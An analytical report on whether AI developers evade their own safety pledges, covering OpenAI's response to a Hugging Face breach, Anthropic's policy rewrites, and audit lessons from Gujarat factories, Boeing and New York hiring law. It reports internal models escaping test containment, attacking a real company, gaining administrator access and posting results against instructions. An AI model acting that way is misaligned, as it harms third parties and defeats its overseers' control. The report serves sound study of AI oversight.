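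OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said that the company was reviewing it with external advisers, under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI then made a series of decisions about training and about Astra, a separate model in development:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision or announcement |
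|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity |
| 18 August | It has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run remains on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large training run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Many activities involving Astra were still on hold, although some training and evaluation continued under the new requirements. The company also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It had taken these precautions before it decided that the model was Critical.

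But OpenAI restarted its largest training run four days before it announced that rating. By the time the instruction to halt clearly applied to Astra, the company had decided that its new safeguards were good enough to proceed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of releasing the model. This order of events is consistent with OpenAI acting early and finishing the work in time, but also with it delaying the rating until the rating no longer required anything inconvenient. Records of when the Safety Advisory Group saw each test result would help show which explanation is right.

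A critical forum post, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, quotes the pledge as requiring a halt until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. Read literally, this wording would let the company resume development after writing down what the safeguards should be, before building them. Other parts of the framework require safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so OpenAI would still have to install them. But under the literal reading, a partial pause and a new set of written requirements might satisfy the pledge, even though many readers would expect "halt further development" to mean that all work stops.

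None of this establishes whether OpenAI should have rated the research model Critical. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved in the breach and was the first model it had designated as Critical, so it had not given the research model that rating by 1 September. It may have assessed the research model and concluded that it fell short. OpenAI compared the research model in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and found Astra considerably better at hacking than Sol. OpenAI also had results for Astra from expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system, which match the definition of Critical more closely than a breach of one company does.

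Scale is a poor measure of ability, however, and the research model had already attacked a real organisation. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models had broad hacking assignments. These resemble the "high level" goal in the definition. Experts could disagree about whether the attack was novel and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. Johnston's own doubts about the wording make it hard to say that OpenAI plainly ignored a Critical result, but the company did not answer when Nolan asked, so outsiders were left without its reasoning.

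OpenAI's statement that Astra was not involved also does not cover related models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model from Astra's family gained administrator access in a separate test run. This does not contradict OpenAI's statement, but it is a reason to want the assessments of related models as well as the one that OpenAI planned to release.

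The breach also reopened the argument about misalignment safeguards. In February OpenAI had said they were necessary when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy. Johnston told Nolan that the model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the safeguards were. Under OpenAI's reading of its rule, this challenge is harder to answer than the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

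OpenAI could answer that the requirement covers large-scale internal deployment, and that a test in a sealed environment is not deployment. It had also switched off some protections to find out what the models could do. Its framework calls for such tests to use a version that hardly ever refuses, so removing refusals was part of the procedure. But a developer can remove refusals and still monitor the model. OpenAI said in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses involving tools. Metz and Stone reported that the models under test lacked the systems that automatically review and block risky activity.

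OpenAI had some warning that its containment was weak. An internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet, Metz and Stone reported, and OpenAI later conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI did act on a warning in another case, withdrawing an internal model that had posted test results publicly against instructions, then returning it to use with better safeguards, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. The law did not require the withdrawal. But that model's safeguards did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI had switched off its deployment safeguards for the hacking evaluation.

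OpenAI says that later testing indicates its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the company had safeguards that would have worked but did not apply them to some of its most dangerous tests. In November, OpenAI wrote that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone, and that it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools.

### Withholding resources: the 20 per cent pledge

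A company can also leave a safety commitment in place but give staff too few resources to carry it out. When OpenAI set up the team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever in July 2023, it pledged that over the next four years it would spend 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured on research into controlling future AI systems. Researchers need large amounts of computing power to train and test models, so the pledge determined how many experiments the team could run.

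OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and moved its remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received its promised share of that power and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Leike's departure by agreeing that the company had more to do. Later that year Altman said OpenAI was still committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company.

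That version of the promise is hard to compare with the original. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for research on one problem, whereas "safety efforts" could include filters that stop a chatbot giving offensive answers. The amount is also unclear. If a company has 100 units of computing capacity when it makes a pledge and 1,000 later, a fifth could mean 20 units or 200. A four-year pledge without yearly targets also lets a company that has fallen behind say it will catch up.

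Leike's public complaint about the team's resources supports the accusation, because he led the team. But he did not say how much computing power it received, and Fortune's sources were anonymous. OpenAI's records of who used its computers would settle the matter if the company first said which work it counted towards the pledge. Disbanding the team did not in itself break the pledge, since other researchers could have used the computing power for the same purpose.

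### Applying the four tests

In the disputes over Codex, Deep Think and Grok, the companies mostly argued that their existing work was enough or that the rule did not apply. The test of substance therefore depends heavily on who decides what a rule covers, and in each case that was the company that wrote it.

| Case | Goal announced? | Rule in force? | Left undone in substance? | Credit claimed? | Evasion? |
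|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex: misalignment safeguards | Yes | Yes | Probably, on the rule's wording; OpenAI says it did not apply | Partly: OpenAI claimed the safeguards, then qualified the claim in the same document | Doubtful, because OpenAI disclosed the gap |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think: new evaluations | Yes | Yes | Unknown; Google says it ran additional tests | Yes | Not established |
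| Grok Code Fast 1: limit on dishonesty | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the framework already exempted coding models | Yes, unless xAI told users about the exemption | Likely, if the Midas Project describes the rule correctly |
| Hugging Face breach: halt at Critical | Yes | Yes | Unknown; it depends on whether the research model was Critical | Yes | Not established |
| OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge | Yes | Yes, in a changed form | Alleged by people familiar with the team | Yes | Plausible, but not established |

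## Is rewriting a safety rule a way of evading it?

A developer that no longer wants to follow one of its own rules can also change it. The Seoul commitments allow this, provided the company publishes the change and its reasons. A company can't evade a rule that it has openly withdrawn, but it could abuse this freedom by dropping each rule just before following it becomes expensive. Four questions help to distinguish abuse from honest correction:

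1. Did the company change the rule well before it had to follow it, or only when it was about to?
2. Did it announce the change to the people who relied on the rule?
3. Did it lower its public claims to match?
4. Did anyone outside the company have a say?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test case because the company has published every version since September 2023 and given reasons for most of the changes.

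### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of model weights. A model that reached a capability threshold needed the next level up. In version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic called it a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

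If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't provide immediately, the company had to:

1. Use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's replies or moving its weights to an isolated network.
2. If no such measure was good enough, withdraw the model from customers, or delete the weights if it couldn't secure them.
3. Pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

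*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, similarly describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before the next level.

However, Anthropic qualified the pledge in a footnote, writing that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The pledge was also incomplete, because Anthropic had not yet worked out most of what ASL-4 would involve. It expected to need that level for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research.

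### Earlier changes to the policy

When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it reviewed the policy's first year and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The new version allowed six months between rounds, because Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

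Extending a deadline after missing it looks suspicious, but Anthropic missed it by only three days and disclosed the lapse, along with others that outsiders probably would not have found. The longer interval does add risk, since a model can improve a great deal in six months.

A change in May 2025 is harder to defend. ASL-3 security was supposed to make it very difficult to steal a model's weights. The standard had previously excluded only thefts by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded thefts by any sophisticated insider, which Anthropic defined as anyone, whatever their skill, who had access to systems that process the weights or could request it for a limited time. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to stop the employees best placed to steal a model. Eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time.

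Anthropic said the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which they were more likely to get by defeating its safeguards than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. But a single thief could put the weights online for anyone to download, so many people could end up with the model even if few were able to steal it.

Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy at Anthropic, later wrote that staff had disagreed about whether ASL-3 was meant to stop such insiders. He thought stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. If he is right, Anthropic reduced the requirement to something it could achieve just before it had to claim compliance. It recorded the change in a footnote and in the policy's changelog. The policy's summary still described the aim as strong protection against "non-state attackers", which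 most readers would take to include an employee stealing for money.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". The policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic covers its duties under laws such as California's SB 53 in a separate document.

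| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | No training or deployment without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Anthropic carries out its own plans and promotes stricter rules for everyone |
| A model that could help experts develop new biological weapons | Anthropic expects to require ASL-4 safeguards | Anthropic applies protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and recommends stronger ones to the industry |
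| Safeguards are not ready | Temporary measures, then withdrawal of the model or a pause in training | A delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Public reporting | Summaries of safety reports when Anthropic deploys a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a published list of safety goals |

Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it defined for practical purposes as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained,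 and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs.

Suppose Anthropic has three competitors with highly capable models, two with excellent safeguards and one with almost none. Anthropic is not in the lead, and not every competitor is careful, so neither condition applies. A single careless competitor is enough to remove the obligation, and this is the situation Anthropic says it fears. Anthropic also admitted that it would often lack the information to know whether either condition applied.

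In April 2026 Anthropic made explicit that it can still choose to pause, and in the July version it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. An outsider could check whether Anthropic had paused training, but would find it hard to show that Anthropic had failed to consider pausing.

Some of the new requirements are stricter than the old ones. The risk reports must cover certain models that Anthropic uses only internally. If the company decides to go ahead with a dangerous model largely because competitors' models are dangerous too, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also publish a comparison of its safeguards with those of its competitors, as far as it knows them, and explain what it has done to encourage regulation.

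### The defence

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, similarly told TIME that stopping would not help anyone, and that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

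But the old footnote already let Anthropic lower its requirements in that situation, which the company acknowledged had "not yet arisen". Competition explains why Anthropic wanted an exit from its pledge, but since the footnote already provided one, competition doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced the pledge.

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would reach the thresholds for ASL-4 within two years. He saw no way to protect the weights against state-backed thieves by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff who assessed a model therefore knew that finding it over the threshold could severely damage the company, with little obvious benefit to the public. He said this put pressure on them to find that models lacked dangerous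 abilities, and encouraged staff to declare that safeguards were on track. He expected assessments to be more honest once finding a model over the threshold no longer led automatically to a pause.

The tests added to that pressure because they often gave no clear answer. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky argued that a pause based on evidence like this would look like a false alarm and persuade few people.

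He also thought rules worked best when they set difficult but achievable goals, as ASL-3 had. It led teams across the company to work together on automated filters for dangerous biological content. He believed Anthropic would otherwise have built weaker filters. But preparing for ASL-4 seemed to offer a choice between long shots and gradual improvements that would probably fall short.

To illustrate how hard the higher levels might be, Anthropic quoted the research organisation RAND, which had judged that SL5, RAND's top security standard, was "currently not possible". This example somewhat overstates the difficulty, because even for the most capable models in version 3.0, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower.

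Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet. It rejected this option because a loose definition would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That would have been means-ends decoupling, and outsiders might have taken years to notice it. An open change at least lets people see that the protection is gone.

### The critics' case

In 2024 two critics of such policies, Hermle and Leicht, predicted that companies would drop them once they became inconvenient. Karnofsky's own view gives that prediction some support. He wrote that he did not believe any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI did pause some training in August 2026, but only for weeks, so the pause doesn't settle whether they are right.

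The prediction fits Anthropic only partly. In 2025 the company activated ASL-3 without being sure that its model had reached the threshold, and it accepted the inconvenience of filters that sometimes blocked legitimate customers. But it dropped the part of the policy that might have stopped its work for years, which was also the clearest test of whether it put safety first.

Critics also object that people had relied on the pledge. One wrote that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index later criticised Anthropic, among others, for weakening its pledge.

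The pressure Karnofsky describes exists because the company that would have to pause also decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic removed most of the consequence of crossing it, but it could have kept the consequence and given the decision to someone outside the company. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and another company official still decide whether the assessment is adequate.

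Some of the pressure remains, because a finding that a model is "highly capable" can still lead to a delay or a compulsory outside review. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the threshold for that finding. The company will not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it by as much, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic published its reasoning, which was that steady progress would give it no strong reason to expect a sudden acceleration. Still, the change makes the finding less likely while Anthropic's models are getting better at AI research.

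The new safety goals have a similar weakness. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than firm commitments, and promises to "strive to avoid" lowering them simply because it can't meet them. Version 3.0 itself lowered a requirement partly because the company doubted it could meet it.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI added a more limited exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

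Anthropic's old footnote was looser than OpenAI's clause because it could apply before a competitor had released anything and did not require Anthropic to stay safer than that competitor. OpenAI's clause keeps more of the original promise than version 3.0 does, because OpenAI's requirements apply unless something specific happens elsewhere.

OpenAI's conditions offer only limited protection, though, because the company itself decides whether they have been met. Standards can also fall a long way even if each company stays slightly safer than the one it is reacting to. If protection were scored out of 100 and a careless developer released a system at 20, a company that previously required 80 could drop to 21 and still be more protective. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI also judges whether it has met that requirement.

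The duty to acknowledge an adjustment is easier to enforce. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard under this clause and told nobody, it would evade its own framework.

### Correction, abandonment or evasion?

Anthropic published version 3.0 two weeks after warning that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, one of the old thresholds. The timing looks bad, although crossing that threshold would not by itself have forced a pause. Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that the model would not dangerously pursue goals of its own. The thresholds that might have stopped development were further off. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the change since February 2025. Anthropic therefore changed the policy before the pledge required a pause, but it did so because it expected that the pledge might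 soon require one.

Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation, and anyone who read the policy could see that the company no longer promised to act alone. But the announcement never mentioned pausing, and the policy's changelog listed only a "comprehensive rewrite" and linked to the announcement. Someone who knew Anthropic mainly for its promise to pause could have read the announcement and the changelog without learning that the promise was gone.

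Outsiders had little influence. The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body, before approving changes, but the trust can't veto them. Karnofsky received private comments on drafts, and the policy took effect the day Anthropic released it.

| Revision | When? | Announced? | Claims lowered? | Outside approval? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
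| Anthropic, October 2024: six months between tests | After it missed a deadline by three days | Yes, with the lapse | Yes | No | Honest correction |
| Anthropic, May 2025: more insiders excluded | Eight days before it activated ASL-3 | Yes, in a footnote and the changelog | Partly | No | Open narrowing, close to evasion |
| Anthropic, February 2026: version 3.0 | Before a pause was due, but when it expected one might be | Yes, though not prominently | Yes, in the policy itself | No | Open abandonment of the pledge to pause alone |
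| OpenAI, April 2025: exception for careless rivals | Before using it | Yes | Yes | No | Open weakening; evasion if OpenAI uses it silently |

A revision is an honest correction when the company has evidence that a step works badly, replaces it with one that serves the same purpose, and admits any past failure to follow the original. It is open abandonment when the company drops a protection without an equivalent replacement, but says so and stops claiming credit for it. The protection is still gone, even if the company had a good reason to drop it, but people who know about the change can respond to it, as patients can when a hospital tells them it has withdrawn a checklist.

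Rewriting a safety rule becomes evasion when the company keeps taking credit for the old rule, or uses the new text to hide that it had broken the old one. Changing a rule just before it applies isn't evasion by itself, but a company that does this repeatedly gives outsiders good reason to discount its next rule.

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed the Seoul commitments among those the policy helped to satisfy. Those commitments include a promise to halt in the extreme case, with no exception for what competitors do, but the delays required by version 3.0 depend on what competitors do. Anthropic could argue that its thresholds now take competitors into account, or it could openly withdraw that part of the promise. If it does neither and still presents itself as keeping the Seoul commitments in full, it will be claiming credit for a pledge that its policy no longer contains.

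## Does external audit make organisations follow their procedures?

An AI developer that writes its own safety rules usually also decides whether it has followed them. In an external audit, an outside party takes over part of that judgement by examining internal evidence to check whether the organisation did what it says it did. But auditors can have reasons to be lenient, and even an accurate report may change nothing if nobody acts on it. The best evidence on both problems comes from an experiment at factories in western India.

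### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrialised Indian state, ordered certain polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. Each plant hired a certified private firm to do the audit. The auditors visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

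The scheme's rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, required its teams to be recertified every two years, and allowed the regulator to strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. But the plant still chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

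Gujarat's regulator thought the audit reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, but they lost. The audits had become what Meyer and Rowan would have called ceremonial inspection, even though the law allowed the state to cut off a plant's electricity.

### What the experiment changed

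The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
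3. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this type, returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. The percentages below are calculated from their estimates for all pollutants combined.

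| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: plant chooses and pays | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New: assigned auditor, central payment, repeat checks, bonuses | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while repeat checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. An auditor who wanted to please a client without attracting attention would choose a false reading in that range.

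Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants under the new system than at plants that had hired them. Differences in skill or honesty between firms can't explain this. The new system didn't end false reporting, since auditors working under it still recorded too many particle readings just below the limit.

### Did the plants pollute less?

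About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A standard deviation describes how widely readings vary from plant to plant. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Pollution fell because the dirtiest plants cleaned up, although most of them remained over the limit. Duflo and colleagues traced this to how the regulator responded to violations. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or cut the plant's power over 70 per cent of the time. It did so less than 10 per cent of the time for plants less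 than one and a half times over, so a truthful audit carried little risk of severe punishment for them.

The size of the fall depends partly on very high readings from a few old-system plants. Capping those readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reason to think the readings were genuine. They also estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and had benefits of about $7,300, but called these numbers far from definitive.

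About three in ten plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year, and the new system did not significantly change that share. Some had closed or believed they were exempt. Others apparently preferred to risk a penalty, and the study found signs that especially dirty plants were among those that did not submit.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the new system got the whole package. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants, and some parts would make little sense alone. Without repeat checks, a better-paid auditor could keep the extra money, or hand some of it back to the plant, and still invent the readings. Repeat checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep winning business. Random assignment at the old price would leave auditors without enough money to do the tests.

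There is some evidence that two parts of the new system, the bonuses and the rechecks, each had an effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonuses began. Something else could have changed at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. Auditors also reported more accurately at old-system plants if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients, presumably because they realised they could be rechecked again.

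The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues acknowledged that over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they checked. The study is still unusual because it measured how changing auditors' incentives affected actual pollution.

### When extra inspections did little

If audits fail, a government could send its own inspectors more often. The same four economists tested this in Gujarat over the same period. The experiment covered 960 plants, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes such trials. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), which shares its title with the summary, reports that they doubled the rate of inspections at a random set of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

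In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues wrote that the plants assigned extra inspections were more than twice as likely as the others to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking a pollution standard. An agency that judged its performance by inspections and citations, as is usual, could have claimed a large improvement.

The researchers' explanation is that inspectors already knew roughly where to look. Left to itself, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year and the plants it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. Random visits mostly reached plants that were not extreme polluters and had little reason to fear a severe penalty. Using records of about 10,000 dealings between plants and the regulator, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average extra inspection cost a plant only half as much as an ordinary one. In the final version of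 their paper, they used a simulation to calculate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, a figure that depends on their model of how plants and officials behave.

An official with discretion over whom to inspect can also choose to leave a friend alone. In this case, the official's knowledge was more valuable than the protection random inspections offered against such favouritism. But the regulator's information about pollution was still poor, and the model implied that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Reliable audits could supply that information, so they are more useful for guiding inspectors than for replacing them.

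### Which factory auditors record violations?

Clothing brands and other large buyers often require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on matters such as working hours and safety, and send private auditors to check. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what affects the results. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Short and colleagues found that auditors recorded fewer violations when:

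- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer;
- the audit team had visited that supplier before;
- the team had less experience or less training;
- everyone on the team was a man.

The result on payment fits the Gujarat experiment, since a supplier has more to lose from a bad report than a buyer does. The other results concern what happens during a visit. In an earlier post on the research, Short and colleagues said they had drawn on studies of "street-level bureaucracy", which examine how front-line officials such as police officers and inspectors use their discretion. An auditor has to decide whether a blocked fire exit is a violation or an oversight that the manager can fix during the visit. An auditor who knows the manager from last year's visit may find it harder to record a violation, and an inexperienced one may not notice the exit at all. The finding on women in audit teams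 is a correlation, and it does not show whether women are stricter or mixed teams work differently.

Short and colleagues counted the violations that auditors recorded, but had no repeat checks to show how many actually existed. A returning team might find fewer violations because the factory had fixed the ones it found the first time. Suppliers who pay for their own audits may also differ from other suppliers in other ways. The Gujarat experiment avoided these problems by assigning auditors at random, but it tested only one package of changes in one industry. The larger study by Short and colleagues adds to it by suggesting that training and familiarity matter as well as money.

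### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor caused a new flight-control system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, and Boeing's own employees had made many of the findings in the certification process.

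The FAA has delegated certification work to manufacturers for decades, because their engineers know the designs and the agency has too few specialists to check everything. Under an earlier system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at Boeing, who reported to the agency. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing selected the employees who represented the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers. Boeing paid their salaries, but they were supposed to judge the aircraft as the government would.

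According to the US House Transportation Committee's final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), in 2013 Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed with the idea. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had considered the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance let designers assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency.

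Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that Boeing's certification documents never evaluated the system as a complete function. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 company survey that the House committee obtained, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

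The FAA's failures went beyond delegation. The committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while it waited for Boeing to correct the software, and grounded it only after the second crash.

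A committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation was more favourable, concluding in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its established process and that delegation was an effective part of it. This is reasonable for the system as a whole, since aircraft certified through delegation have a very good safety record. It is less reassuring about the MAX, because the process loses much of its purpose if staff can follow it correctly without telling the regulator what a system does.

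After the House report, Boeing said it had made mistakes and learned hard lessons. In a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements, though a jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged. Before the agreement, Congress had passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the employees a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf, and forbids the manufacturer to interfere with their work.

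### New York's law on hiring software

New York City tried relying on audits with very little government checking. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain software to select job applicants or staff for promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the software for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results on their websites, and tell applicants that they use the software. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

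An audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.6. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may be a sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 complies if it publishes that ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job-seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may not apply to the city as a whole. The students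 also could not see notices sent only to applicants.

The study could not establish how many of the 95 per cent broke the law. Software is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion, such as a manager's. Two employers could use the same program and truthfully give different answers about whether the law applies, depending on how much their managers say they rely on it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

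*Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. When an employer has posted no audit, an outsider can't tell which of several explanations is correct:

| What the employer did | Has it broken the law? |
|---|---|
| Used no such software | No |
| Used it, but gave its output too little weight for the law to apply | No |
| Said that it gave the output little weight, when managers relied on it | Yes |
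| Commissioned an audit and kept the result private | Yes |
| Posted the audit where the students didn't find it | Probably not |

The case in the third row is the one relevant to evasion, but it leaves the same public record as the first two. xAI and OpenAI argued publicly that a safety rule did not cover one of their models, whereas a New York employer can decide that it is exempt without telling anyone.

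The audits that employers published were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers may have withheld worse results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many products on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers may withhold poor results because a published ratio of, say, 0.6 could help someone sue them for discrimination, which could cost far more than the fine for publishing nothing. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began and did not answer when the researchers asked about it.

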